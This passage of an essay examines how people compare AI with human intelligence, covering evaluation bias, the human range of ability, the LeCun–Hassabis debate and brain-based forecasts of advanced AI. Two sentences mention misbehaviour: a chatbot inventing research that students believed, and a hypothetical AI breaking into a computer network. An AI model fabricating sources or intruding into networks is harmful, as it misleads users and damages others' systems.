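Fluent writing may encourage that mistake. People who are unsure may hesitate or struggle to explain themselves, but a chatbot can write a wrong answer as quickly and smoothly as a right one. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) links instant, fluent answers to a loss of the signs of difficulty that normally prompt people to check, especially among novices. For example, the students in Cun's study who thought the AI's passage was at least as good as the student-written one believed the research it had invented was real.

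Some people also attribute humanlike minds to machines, a tendency called anthropomorphism. Yasseri and colleagues review decades of research in which people were polite to computers and judged their personalities, despite knowing they were machines. Being polite to a computer doesn't require believing it has a mind, but according to *Chatbots as social companions* (2023), at least some users perceive consciousness in chatbots. Whether they are mistaken is disputed, and a conscious system would not necessarily be intelligent.

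Fernandes's first experiment has nearly all the data needed to calculate the error defined earlier, because participants also estimated how many problems they would have solved without AI and how many ChatGPT would have solved alone. The best available figure for actual human performance is the average score of the 3,543 people in Jansen's study who attempted the same problems unaided.

| Out of 20 problems | Believed score | Actual score |
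|---|---|---|
| Person without AI | 11.6 | 9.45 |
| ChatGPT alone | 17.7 | 13.65 |
| Person minus ChatGPT | −6.1 | −4.2 |

The error is −6.1 − (−4.2) = −1.9. Participants overestimated both scores, but they overestimated ChatGPT's by more, so they thought humans were about two questions further behind ChatGPT than they were. The average estimate for ChatGPT is slightly unreliable, because the answers varied too much to have all been between 0 and 20. But the two score groups without this problem had average estimates of 17.7 and 18.0, which lead to the same conclusion.

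Participants estimated their own unaided scores, not those of people in general. They also expected to do better than about two-thirds of the other participants, so they would probably have given the average person a lower score and put humans even further behind. However, all of them had just used ChatGPT for every problem, and people who rarely use AI may have a lower opinion of it.

GPT-4o is also an old model by 2026 standards. If a newer model got all 20 of these problems right and people still expected an AI system to get 17.7, they would be underestimating the newer model.

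## Human ability as the yardstick for machines

Giving people and models the same test avoids the problems of counting connections. But someone still has to choose the tasks, set the conditions and decide what counts as a good human result, and each choice can bias the comparison. Anthropocentrism in evaluation means judging a machine by human standards without good reason to think that those standards suit it. For example, someone is being anthropocentric if they deny that a program really plays chess because it examines millions of positions. This is different from anthropomorphism, as when someone thinks a chatbot feels regret because it writes "I'm sorry".

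In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human terms for language models are common and becoming more so. They argue that these terms carry assumptions, such as that a model must reason in ordinary language or that human tests will suit it. Researchers who think of a model as a kind of person may therefore give it tests designed for people and interpret its mistakes as they would a person's.

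### Failures caused by the test

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two errors that make people underrate language models. One, which they call "auxiliary oversight", is concluding that a model lacks an ability because it failed a test, when something unrelated to that ability caused the failure.

In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are rusty", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", eight words earlier. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled difficult sentences of this kind better than language models did. Andrew Lampinen then pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen the sentences without any introduction. When he included a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with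 more nested clauses than the people had faced.

Researchers who study animals have made the same mistake. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, describe a task in which an experimenter puts a reward in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there and then shows a dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward, so researchers concluded that dogs could not keep track of hidden objects. Later work suggested that the container had distracted them, and other tests indicate that they can keep track of hidden objects.

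The risk is that a model's defenders can explain away any failure this way. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person at puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" (MNQ). Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell repeated the puzzles with the alphabet in a shuffled order. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's team replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models did badly unless they could run code. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the shuffled alphabet as they go.

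Lampinen removed the suspected obstacle and the models stopped failing, which is strong evidence that they already had the ability. Without such a test, it is a guess that a model failed only because of the counting. The reason for the failure also may not matter to someone who needs the shuffled puzzle solved.

### Successes by a non-human route

"Mechanistic chauvinism" is Millière and Rathkopf's term for dismissing a machine's success because the machine did not achieve it the way a person would. In their example, a network that has learned a method for adding any two numbers can add, even if no person uses that method. A program that has only memorised a list of sums can't add, because it fails on any sum that is not on the list.

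In 2022 Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a small network they had trained on modular addition, in which totals wrap around as they do on a clock. The network had learned to turn the numbers into waves and combine them with trigonometry. Few people would add this way, but the method worked for pairs of numbers that were not in the training data.

An unfamiliar method can still be a reason for caution if it fails in unexpected cases. Voudouris and colleagues cite networks that recognise objects in photographs, sometimes more accurately than people. Image changes that people cannot see can make the networks' accuracy collapse, which suggests that they rely heavily on textures and other surface patterns. Voudouris and colleagues compare these networks to Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from its owner.

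Even that evidence is partly anthropocentric. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, discusses an experiment in which Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone showed people meaningless images that networks had confidently labelled as objects. When people had to choose from a fixed list of labels, as the networks do, they were good at predicting which label the network had chosen. Some of the networks' apparent mistakes may have come from not being allowed to answer "none of these". This does not explain why changes that people cannot see mislead a network, so it removes only part of the objection.

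### An inflated picture of human performance

The philosopher Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for judging animals or machines against an exaggerated idea of what humans can do. People get this idea from introspection or tradition rather than from measurement.

Buckner's main example is the complaint that neural networks need far more training examples than people. If an infant plays with a new toy for ten minutes and then recognises it, most people would count that as one example. But people need to see about 10 to 12 images a second to perceive continuous motion. At that rate, the infant sees 6,000 to 7,200 images of the toy in ten minutes, from many angles. The brain also replays experiences during sleep, so Buckner argues that a fair count could be tens of thousands.

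Counting each view of an object as a separate example narrows the gap between infants and machines but does not close it. Consecutive views of a toy are nearly identical, so thousands of them teach less than thousands of different photographs. The recount also narrows the gap less for board games. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, played more than 100 million games against itself. Buckner estimates that Lee has played no more than 50,000 in his lifetime, so AlphaGo played at least 2,000 times as many. Buckner is right that an infant learns from more than one example, but people still seem to learn from much less data than machines do.

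Some tests of AI models have a similar flaw, because their developers never checked how people would do on them. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, took 30 questions from each of nine such tests and gave them to 117 people. The tests covered topics such as irony, moral judgement and what other people believe. On average, people agreed with the official answer only 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether remarks were supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was officially "unsupportive", but people rated it 69 on average, on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive.

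A model that scored 75% across these tests would agree with the official answers more often than people do, even though its score would seem well short of human understanding. Ying and colleagues chose subjects on which opinions differ, so the result doesn't apply to tests of arithmetic or programming. But it does show why an evaluation needs a measured human score instead of an assumed 100%.

### Turing on the wish to be superior

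People have measured machines against humans since the beginning of AI. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with an imitation game, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He recognised that a machine might lose because it thinks very differently from a person, but argued that this worry would be irrelevant if a machine played well. The game can therefore provide evidence that a machine has an ability, but little evidence that it lacks one.

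Turing also considered the "heads in the sand" objection that thinking machines would be so dreadful that we should hope and believe they are impossible. He thought few people said this so openly, but that the feeling affected most who considered the question. He wrote that we like to believe humans are superior to the rest of creation, and that intellectuals may feel this most strongly because they value thinking more than others do. He thought the objection called for consolation rather than refutation.

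The passage suggests a motive for the anthropocentric errors above, and the experiments on public bias against AI work provide some evidence for it. But people can believe something because it comforts them and still be right, so the motive doesn't establish how capable machines are.

### The human range

People often treat human intelligence as a ceiling, or at least as a point where progress should slow down. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, objected that people picture a scale running from a "village idiot" to Einstein. He argued that on a longer scale with room for mice, chimpanzees and possible machines, the two would be at almost the same point, since all humans have nearly the same brain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used this picture in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and concluded that AI could take a long time to reach the bottom of the human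 range and then pass through it very quickly.

The picture has no units, so how closely people are bunched depends on what the scale measures. On a scale of cortical neurons, people are spread widely. Some have about twice as many as others, while the average person has only about two and a half times as many as a chimpanzee.

AI Impacts (2020) took a more direct approach by checking how long machines needed to pass from beginner to expert human level at particular tasks. Chess took around 50 years. For three other tasks, the researchers also estimated how long machines took to reach the human range and how long they continued to improve after leaving it:

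| Task | Time to reach the human range | Time to cross it | Further progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| English draughts | about 4 years | about 38 years | 13 years, to perfect play |
| Go | up to 19 years | more than 30 years | 3 years, to 2020 |
| Recognising images | more than 14 years | 3 years | 5 years, to 2020 |

In draughts and Go, the human range runs from beginner level to play better than any person's. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) covers the period from a first attempt in 1951 to perfect play in 2007, and machines took about two-thirds of that period to cross the human range. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) dates beginner level to 1987 or earlier and superhuman play to 2017. These long crossings are evidence against the idea that machines always pass quickly through the human range.

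Image recognition fits Bostrom's prediction better. The test used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and an answer counted as correct if any of its five guesses named the right category. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), machines took more than 14 years to match an untrained person and only 3 more to match a trained one. The range from untrained to trained does not extend to the best person in the world.

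Years are also an imperfect measure of distance, because progress depends on how much money and computing power people devote to a problem. AI may take decades to master a game simply because few researchers work on it. The difference between a chess beginner and a champion also comes largely from practice, whereas Yudkowsky's picture is about differences between brains. The data therefore show that human performance varies widely at some tasks, but they don't measure how far apart human brains are on a general scale.

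The history of game-playing machines counts against measuring ability by the number of connections. A beginner and a champion have the same kind of brain, with roughly similar numbers of neurons and synapses as far as anyone knows, yet machines took decades to get from beginner to champion level.

Machines kept improving at all three tasks in the table after passing the human standard, so these cases give no reason to think that progress must stop at the top of the human range. Systems that learn mainly by imitating people are more likely to slow down there, because human examples contain little guidance on how to do better than any human. But developers can add other kinds of training. AlphaGo, for example, learned first from human games and then by playing against itself.

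### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

Calling human intelligence "general" is another way to treat humans as special, and it makes matching human intelligence the natural goal for AI. In December 2025 two leading researchers argued in public about whether the word is accurate. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and that our impression of being general is "simply an illusion". Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* records an earlier talk in Paris in which he made the same objection, calling "artificial general intelligence" a misnomer.

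Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would do well in every possible environment. Hassabis made a weaker claim about general intelligence, that a brain with enough time, memory and data could learn anything a computer can compute. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent.

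LeCun's main example was chess. He said people are bad at it because they have too little memory to explore many possible sequences of moves. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, argues that Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since ordinary computers now play much better. The paper also cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that some tasks people find hard, such as chess, are much easier for computers than tasks people find easy, such as walking. It concludes that evolution adapted humans to a particular set of tasks and that people overlook the rest.

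Hassabis found it more impressive that people invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This is a good point, since people have learned to do many things that evolution could not have prepared them for. The Carlsen example is also less decisive than it looks, because "good" always depends on a comparison. A chess program is good compared with known opponents, but nobody knows how close either it or Carlsen comes to perfect play.

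In a further reply, LeCun used the number of synapses in the brain. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is simply on or off, deciding whether a pattern is present means answering yes or no for every possible combination of a million signals. A rule that does this is called a Boolean function. LeCun credited the brain with 100 trillion synapses and allowed a generous 32 bits for each, which makes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits. He then compared:

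- possible combinations of signals: 2^1,000,000, or about 10^301,030
- possible functions: about 2^(10^301,030)
- functions a brain could represent: at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15)

The brain can therefore represent only a vanishingly small share of the possible functions. This calculation uses the number of synapses only to set an upper limit on what a brain can store, which is a sound use of it. Unlike the connection-count argument, it doesn't depend on the idea that more synapses mean greater intelligence.

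But the calculation rules out generality for every finite system. By the same arithmetic, a brain could represent all the functions of at most 51 on-or-off signals, and one with a million times as many synapses could do so for only 71. Almost all of these functions are lists of yeses and noes with no pattern, which nobody would need to learn. LeCun's argument shows that people are not universal, which Hassabis had already accepted, but not how well they do across the problems that have some pattern to find.

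Goldfeder and colleagues reply that what a brain can do in principle matters less than what it can do with limited time, memory and attention. That is a fair standard for comparing people with machines, and both are specialised by that standard, to different degrees and in different directions. The researchers disagree mainly about which limits to consider when they use the word "general". Goldfeder's team would drop the word and judge AI by how quickly it learns new tasks, including valuable ones that people can't do.

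LeCun also used synapse counts in a February 2024 interview excerpted in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?*. He multiplied a cat's 800 million neurons by 2,000 synapses each to get 1.6 trillion synapses, which he called equivalent to a language model's parameters. GPT-4 reportedly had about 1.76 trillion parameters, yet he considered a cat smarter than the best AI. Hinton also compared connections with parameters, but concluded that a network much smaller than the brain could know more than a person. LeCun and Hinton disagree about how capable the models are, but both comparisons contradict premise 3 of the connection-count argument.

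### The uneven profile of AI in late 2026

Two results from November 2026 suggest that intelligence is not a single scale. If it were, a system that could solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics should have little trouble with ordinary research work. That month, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published by Epoch AI the same month, tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

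The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and were poor at identifying the most important findings. They also chose their own output over better human work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when Epoch graded it by hand against the staff standard, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so even a comparison between machines can depend on the kind of test.

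The results don't show that the models are less intelligent than people in general. Epoch's employees are specialists, and most people would probably fail the same tasks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. The system that proved the Riemann hypothesis may not have been among the six that Epoch tested. Even so, no person had found a proof in more than 160 years, while Epoch's employees routinely do work that none of these models did well enough.

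To turn such results into a single ranking, someone has to decide how much each task counts. Suppose a machine scores 100 in mathematics and 65 in research work, while a person scores 20 and 100. If mathematics has a weight of w and research work has the remaining 1 − w, their totals are:

- machine: 100w + 65(1 − w)
- person: 20w + 100(1 − w)

The machine is ahead if w is greater than about 0.30, and the person is ahead if it is smaller. The scores alone don't determine which weight is right.

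In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) recommend describing an AI system with a profile instead of a rank. One model might be more accurate than another but worse at judging when it is likely to be wrong, or more creative but more likely to make things up. They present this as a way to avoid both "mind blindness", dismissing a machine because it is not biological, and "mind projection", inferring a humanlike inner life from fluent writing.

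A profile of abilities is harder to use than a ranking, and averages can still be informative when abilities rise and fall together. A newer model often beats an older one on nearly every test, in which case the weight given to each test hardly affects the comparison. The weighting matters a great deal when a machine is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

### Reasons to keep comparing machines with people

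People need to know which human work a system can do. A hospital considering an AI system for reading scans has to compare the system's errors with those of its current radiologists. A school or government planning for changes in employment needs the same kind of information, which a test that made no reference to people would not provide.

METR expresses this comparison in units of human time. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it can complete in about half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared nine existing benchmarks and found large differences between kinds of work. The time horizon of Tesla's self-driving system was doubling about every 20 months, more slowly than in other areas. METR expected time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders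 of magnitude. The figures are from July 2025 and many were extrapolations, but they show that a human yardstick works well for one kind of task at a time.

People are the only possible standard for some questions, such as whether a joke is funny or a remark is supportive, because the answer depends on how people react. Ying and colleagues distinguish between "human-level" AI, which gets as many answers right as people do, and "human-like" AI, which also reproduces their doubts, disagreements and mistakes. A human-like model may be easier to work with because people can predict what it will do. But in mathematics or predicting the shapes of proteins, copying human mistakes would make a model worse.

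Millière and Rathkopf also accept human abilities as a starting point for research. People understand memory and reasoning mainly from their own case, so they have to begin by looking for something similar in machines. The error is to treat similarity to humans as a requirement for having an ability, because then no experiment could show that a machine has it.

### A fourth displacement

Some researchers see the difficulty of giving up the human yardstick as part of a longer history. Cambria, Mao and colleagues (2026), including Hinton, describe AI as the fourth major "decentering" of humanity. Copernicus removed the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin showed that humans are one species among others, and Freud argued that the conscious self is not in charge of its own mind. The researchers argue that AI now displaces humans from the top of the scale of intelligence.

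The idea comes from Freud, who described the first three displacements as wounds to human self-love and counted his own work among them. To support a fourth, Cambria's team points to systems such as AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. The claim doesn't depend on whether machines are conscious, because it concerns what they can do. The team describes AI's present achievements as strong performance on particular tasks under specified conditions, not as "broad 'cognitive superiority'".

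That qualification limits the thesis. If AI is ahead at some tasks and behind at others, then humans are not the best at everything, but that was already true once calculators surpassed them at arithmetic. The stronger claim, that humans have lost their place at the top, needs evidence about the whole range of tasks, and Cambria's team offers examples instead of new data. The historical pattern can't supply that evidence, because people's past mistake about the position of the Earth has no bearing on how well a machine can do research.

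The team's explanation of why people resist the idea is also hard to test. The team argues that people who dismiss AI as a mere tool and people who fear it as a rival are both defending a flattering image of humanity. Some people may well react for that reason. But someone may doubt a model because it failed a fair test, or fear one because it broke into a computer network, and attributing these reactions to wounded pride doesn't address the evidence behind them.

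AI also differs from the earlier cases. Copernicus and Darwin corrected beliefs that had always been false, namely that the Earth was at the centre of the universe and that humans were unrelated to other animals. But even if machines now surpass people at mathematics, earlier generations were right to think that humans were the best mathematicians on Earth.

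## Forecasts of advanced AI built on the size of the brain

Premise 4 of the connection-count argument is that machines will match humans when, and only when, they match the brain's count. Forecasters have used versions of this idea since the 1970s to estimate when advanced AI will arrive. They usually measure the brain's size in computation instead of connections, because people can buy computing power and its price has fallen for decades. A forecaster estimates how much computation the brain's abilities require, then works out when developers can afford that much.

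### Moravec's estimate from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known early forecast of this kind. His paper *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understood its function unusually well, and engineers had already written robot vision programs that did something similar.

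About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. The retina processes about ten images a second. A vision program needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

1,000,000 detections × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second

Computer scientists call a million instructions per second 1 MIPS, so this is 1,000 MIPS. The whole brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gives

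1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS

or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. An instruction is not quite the same as a FLOP, but this figure is near the low end of the range that Carlsmith calculated two decades later.

The last step assumes that each cubic centimetre of brain does as much useful work as the same volume of retina. In the 1980s, Moravec instead scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10 trillion operations per second for the whole brain, a tenth of his later figure. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) explains that he switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The estimate therefore depended heavily on which feature of the brain he used for scaling.

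Moravec offered two checks on the result. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with chips that did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer. That is about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and he thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But Moravec had no independent evidence for that fraction, which can vary enormously between tasks. By his own estimate, people do general-purpose calculation at less than a millionth of a MIPS, which would be less than one part in 10¹⁴ of the brain's power.

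His other check used the number of connections. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers had typically had about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, so a machine with that much memory should run at about 100 million MIPS, the same as his estimate from the retina. The agreement is weak evidence, because the one-byte figure was a guess and computers have that ratio of memory to speed because it suits their users.

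Moravec's forecast date also depended on price. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of 100 of his target, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he thought nobody would use one to imitate a single person. He argued that humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. Computer performance was doubling about every year at the time, and he predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

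### Hardware without the software

Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, found that prices at the time were in line with his curve. She converted his 100 million MIPS to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s and calculated that this much computing cost about $3 an hour. The $10,000 graphics chip that Carlsmith described in 2020 could perform three times as many operations per second, so hardware equivalent to Moravec's estimate for the brain cost roughly $3,000. Moravec's forecast that it would cost $1,000 in the 2020s was at least close.

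Grace questioned the $1,000 threshold. A computer that could replace a worker earning $50 an hour for three years would be worth about $1 million, so companies should be willing to build one long before the price fell to $1,000. At the rate prices were falling at the time, that difference makes the predicted date more than a decade earlier. She noted that if hardware were all that mattered and Moravec's estimate were right, machines should already have been replacing people in 2015.

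Moravec had estimated the computation needed to run an efficient program that does what the brain does, but nobody had written such a program. He expected software to keep up with hardware, and in *Power and Presence* (1998) he describes the arrival of intelligent machines as "paced by the growth of computing power". His main evidence was that AI researchers made slow progress from 1960 to 1990, when they worked with computers of about 1 MIPS. When their computers became faster in the 1990s, programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive cars over long distances.

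This history supports the view that a lack of hardware can hold AI back, but it doesn't show that researchers will find the right software as soon as the hardware is ready. The retina is also a favourable case, because it performs a fairly fixed job that engineers knew how to imitate. Most of what people do depends on learning. Moravec foresaw that large computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, would do the training and then copy the results into many robots, but he left the computation required for learning out of his forecast.

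By Grace's conversion of Moravec's estimate, the supercomputer Fugaku was about 13,000 times as fast as the human brain by 2020, yet it still could not match people. Unless Moravec's estimate was far too low, hardware as fast as the brain is not enough for human-level AI. That counts against the "when" half of premise 4, at least if matching the brain means matching its speed.

His estimate could have been too low. Grace compared it with three from Sandberg and Bostrom's report on simulating the brain at different levels of detail, which ranged from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. At 2015 prices, computing at those rates would have cost between $100,000 and $1 trillion an hour. But those figures are for simulating how the brain works, which may take far more computation than matching its abilities.

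### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a report that tried to estimate when someone could afford to train a network as capable as the brain, not just run one. Her report uses several "biological anchors", which are estimates of the computation advanced AI needs, based on facts about brains or evolution.

Holden Karnofsky, also of Open Philanthropy, wrote a summary for general readers, *Forecasting transformative AI*. He defines transformative AI as AI powerful enough to cause a "qualitatively different future", and focuses on systems that could automate scientific research. Cotra assumed that such a system would be about ten times the size of a human brain, because artificial networks might be less efficient. She based her measure of size on Carlsmith's work on computation, not on a count of synapses.

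The system also has to learn through trial and error, and longer tries cost more. In simplified form:

training computation = computation per second × seconds per try × number of tries

If each try takes a day of thought instead of a second, and the network needs the same number of tries, training requires 86,400 times as much computation. A tenfold mistake about the size of the brain is small by comparison. Karnofsky notes that the report's reviewers found its treatment of task length the most contentious part.

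The right length is hard to determine because people can divide long tasks into short ones. A network that has learned to write a good next sentence can write an essay by doing so repeatedly, without having practised on whole essays. Training a machine to do scientific research may take relatively little compute if research can be divided in the same way, but it takes much more if the machine has to practise on whole projects that last months.

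Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes five anchors, which Cotra combined in a weighted average. Several assume a brain-sized network but differ in how far ahead it must learn to plan, from seconds to years. Another estimates how much computation all animal brains performed over evolution, about 10⁴⁵ FLOP. At Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, one brain performs about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the 2 billion seconds Hinton gives for a lifetime. Biology therefore provides no single obvious target, and plausible choices can differ by 20 orders of magnitude.

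Training the kind of system Cotra had in mind would have cost around a million trillion dollars at the time, far more than all the wealth in the world. But she expected computing to become cheaper, methods to improve, and AI companies to spend more, eventually $1 trillion or more. Her forecast depended on when companies would be able to afford the training. She put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

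One comparison in Karnofsky's summary is hard to reconcile with premise 4. By the report's measure, GPT-3 was slightly smaller than a mouse's brain, yet Karnofsky thought its writing resembled that of a person who spends no more than a second thinking about each word. If that is roughly right, a network far smaller than the human brain could do something that only humans had done before. A mouse can do many things that GPT-3 could not, so size may still be some guide to the range of a system's abilities, but it was a poor guide to which abilities would come first.

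### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised both Moravec and Cotra for assuming that brains and machines use computation similarly enough to predict from the brain when advanced AI will arrive. Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes his argument at length. Yudkowsky pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI needs 20 watts, or that it will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with that much power. He thought that matching the brain's computation was just as uninformative. Human engineers design programs by understanding problems, he argued, whereas evolution works by blind trial and error, so the amount of computation evolution used is "just not a relevant fact".

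He also doubted that a brain-sized version of the networks of the time would work at all. He suspected that scaling up GPT-3's exact design would stop bringing much improvement not very far beyond GPT-3's level. He thought human-level AI would probably come from a method nobody yet knew, and that Cotra's figures might not describe properties such a system would have.

Karnofsky replied that Cotra was not predicting which method would succeed. She argued in her report that by the time anyone could afford to train a brain-sized network, someone would plausibly have built transformative AI, either that way or more cheaply. He calls this a "soft upper bound" on how long transformative AI will take. This keeps a weaker form of the "when" half of premise 4 but drops the "only when" half, since a better method could arrive sooner and need much less computation.

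He also responded to the comparison with electrical power. He would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI systematically improved as it used more power for computing, if it had shown insect-like abilities at around an insect's power consumption, and if there were no better measure. He thought computation came much closer to meeting those conditions. He also argued that people can use computation at least as intelligently as natural selection did, so the evolutionary figure has some relevance as an upper limit.

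A commenter on the reply thought it missed the main point. If evolution and human research search for intelligence along very different paths, knowing the length of one path reveals little about the length of the other. An upper limit can also be correct but too high to be useful, such as knowing only that a journey will take less than a thousand years.

Scaling laws support part of Karnofsky's case because they closely relate computation to the performance of AI models, and nobody has done the same for watts. But these laws cover only AI models, so Cotra still needed a conversion from brains to machines, and Yudkowsky rejected that step.

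Later progress has partly supported each side. Developers went well beyond GPT-3 with larger networks of the same general kind, contrary to what Yudkowsky suspected, although they also changed how they train and use them. Yudkowsky's timing looks more accurate than Karnofsky's. Karnofsky read him as expecting human-level AI between about 2025 and 2040, while Karnofsky's own central estimate for transformative AI was around 2060.

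Yudkowsky had also cited "Platt's law", a half-serious rule that people always predict human-level AI is about 30 years away. Cotra's median was almost exactly 30 years away, and Yudkowsky suspected that she had unconsciously adjusted her assumptions to get a comfortable answer. Karnofsky disputed how well the law fits past forecasts. He added that, for a few decades, it had been reasonable to predict that human-level AI was a few decades away. He considered Moravec's 1988 prediction of human-level AI between 2010 and 2020 impressive for its time, since most people then thought it was far off.

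### The 2026 reassessment

By 2026, many people who follow AI closely thought a central date in the 2050s was too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander argued that Cotra had been wrong mainly about how fast the available computation would grow. He drew on John Crox's 2025 review, which compared her assumptions and those in Tom Davidson's 2023 update with later data from Epoch AI.

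The relevant quantity is effective compute, the amount of computation available multiplied by how efficiently developers use it. In the table, the expected growth in computation is the expected total divided by the expected algorithmic progress.

| Growth per year | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
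| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The number 3.6 appears twice by coincidence. Cotra and Davidson's estimates of the growth in computation were fairly close, and about three-quarters of the error, on a logarithmic scale, came from their estimates of algorithmic progress.

Cotra had relied mostly on one study of image recognition. It found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, fell 44-fold in seven years, or by half every 16 months, which is an improvement of about 68% a year. She lowered the figure to 30% because researchers can make unusually fast progress on a narrow, well-defined test. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that this test instead understated progress, because matching AlexNet was an easy task with little room left for improvement, and methods improved much faster at the frontier. Cotra had warned that she spent less time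 on this part of the model than on any other.

The observed figure of 3.0 is itself uncertain, since estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. Even so, a simple calculation shows why growth rates matter so much. If effective compute grows by the same factor g every year and has to increase by a total factor G, the number of years required is

years = log G / log g

Alexander describes the distance from 2020 to human-level AI as about 12 orders of magnitude, so G is 10¹². GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, so training a human-level AI would take the equivalent of about 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 methods. The table also gives the results if the true gap is ten times smaller or larger.

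| Required increase | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ | 19.8 | 10.7 |
| 10¹² | 21.6 | 11.7 |
| 10¹³ | 23.4 | 12.6 |

With 2020 as the starting year, the middle row gives a date of about 2042 at the slower growth rate and 2032 at the faster one. A tenfold error in the required computation moves the date by one or two years, while choosing the wrong one of these growth rates moves it by ten. A forecaster can therefore misjudge the brain's size by a factor of ten and still get a reasonable date, but probably needs the right growth rate.

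This calculation is much simpler than Cotra's model, whose central date was later than 2042. It also assumes that the computation required is proportional to the size of the brain. If a network ten times larger also needs ten times as much training data, as the Chinchilla results suggest, training it takes 100 times as much computation. A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's size would then move the date by about two to four years.

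The brain estimate affects the forecast more when growth is slow and the range of estimates is wide. Grace considered only hardware and assumed that prices fell tenfold every four years. The estimates she compared differed by more than 11 orders of magnitude, so they implied dates spread over almost half a century.

When Crox put Epoch AI's growth figures into Davidson's model, the model predicted human-level AI in 2030. Alexander concludes that the anchors held up. He finds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so the model gives almost the same date with only the most plausible anchor, a network the size of a human brain that can plan hours to days ahead.

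The calculation above is a reason to be cautious about that conclusion, because if a tenfold change in the anchor barely moves the date, an accurate date is only weak evidence for the anchor. At 10.7-fold growth, a forecast that was right to within two years would be compatible with a target about 100 times too high or too low. The corrected date of 2030 also hasn't arrived, so for now it agrees only with other people's forecasts, not with an observed result.

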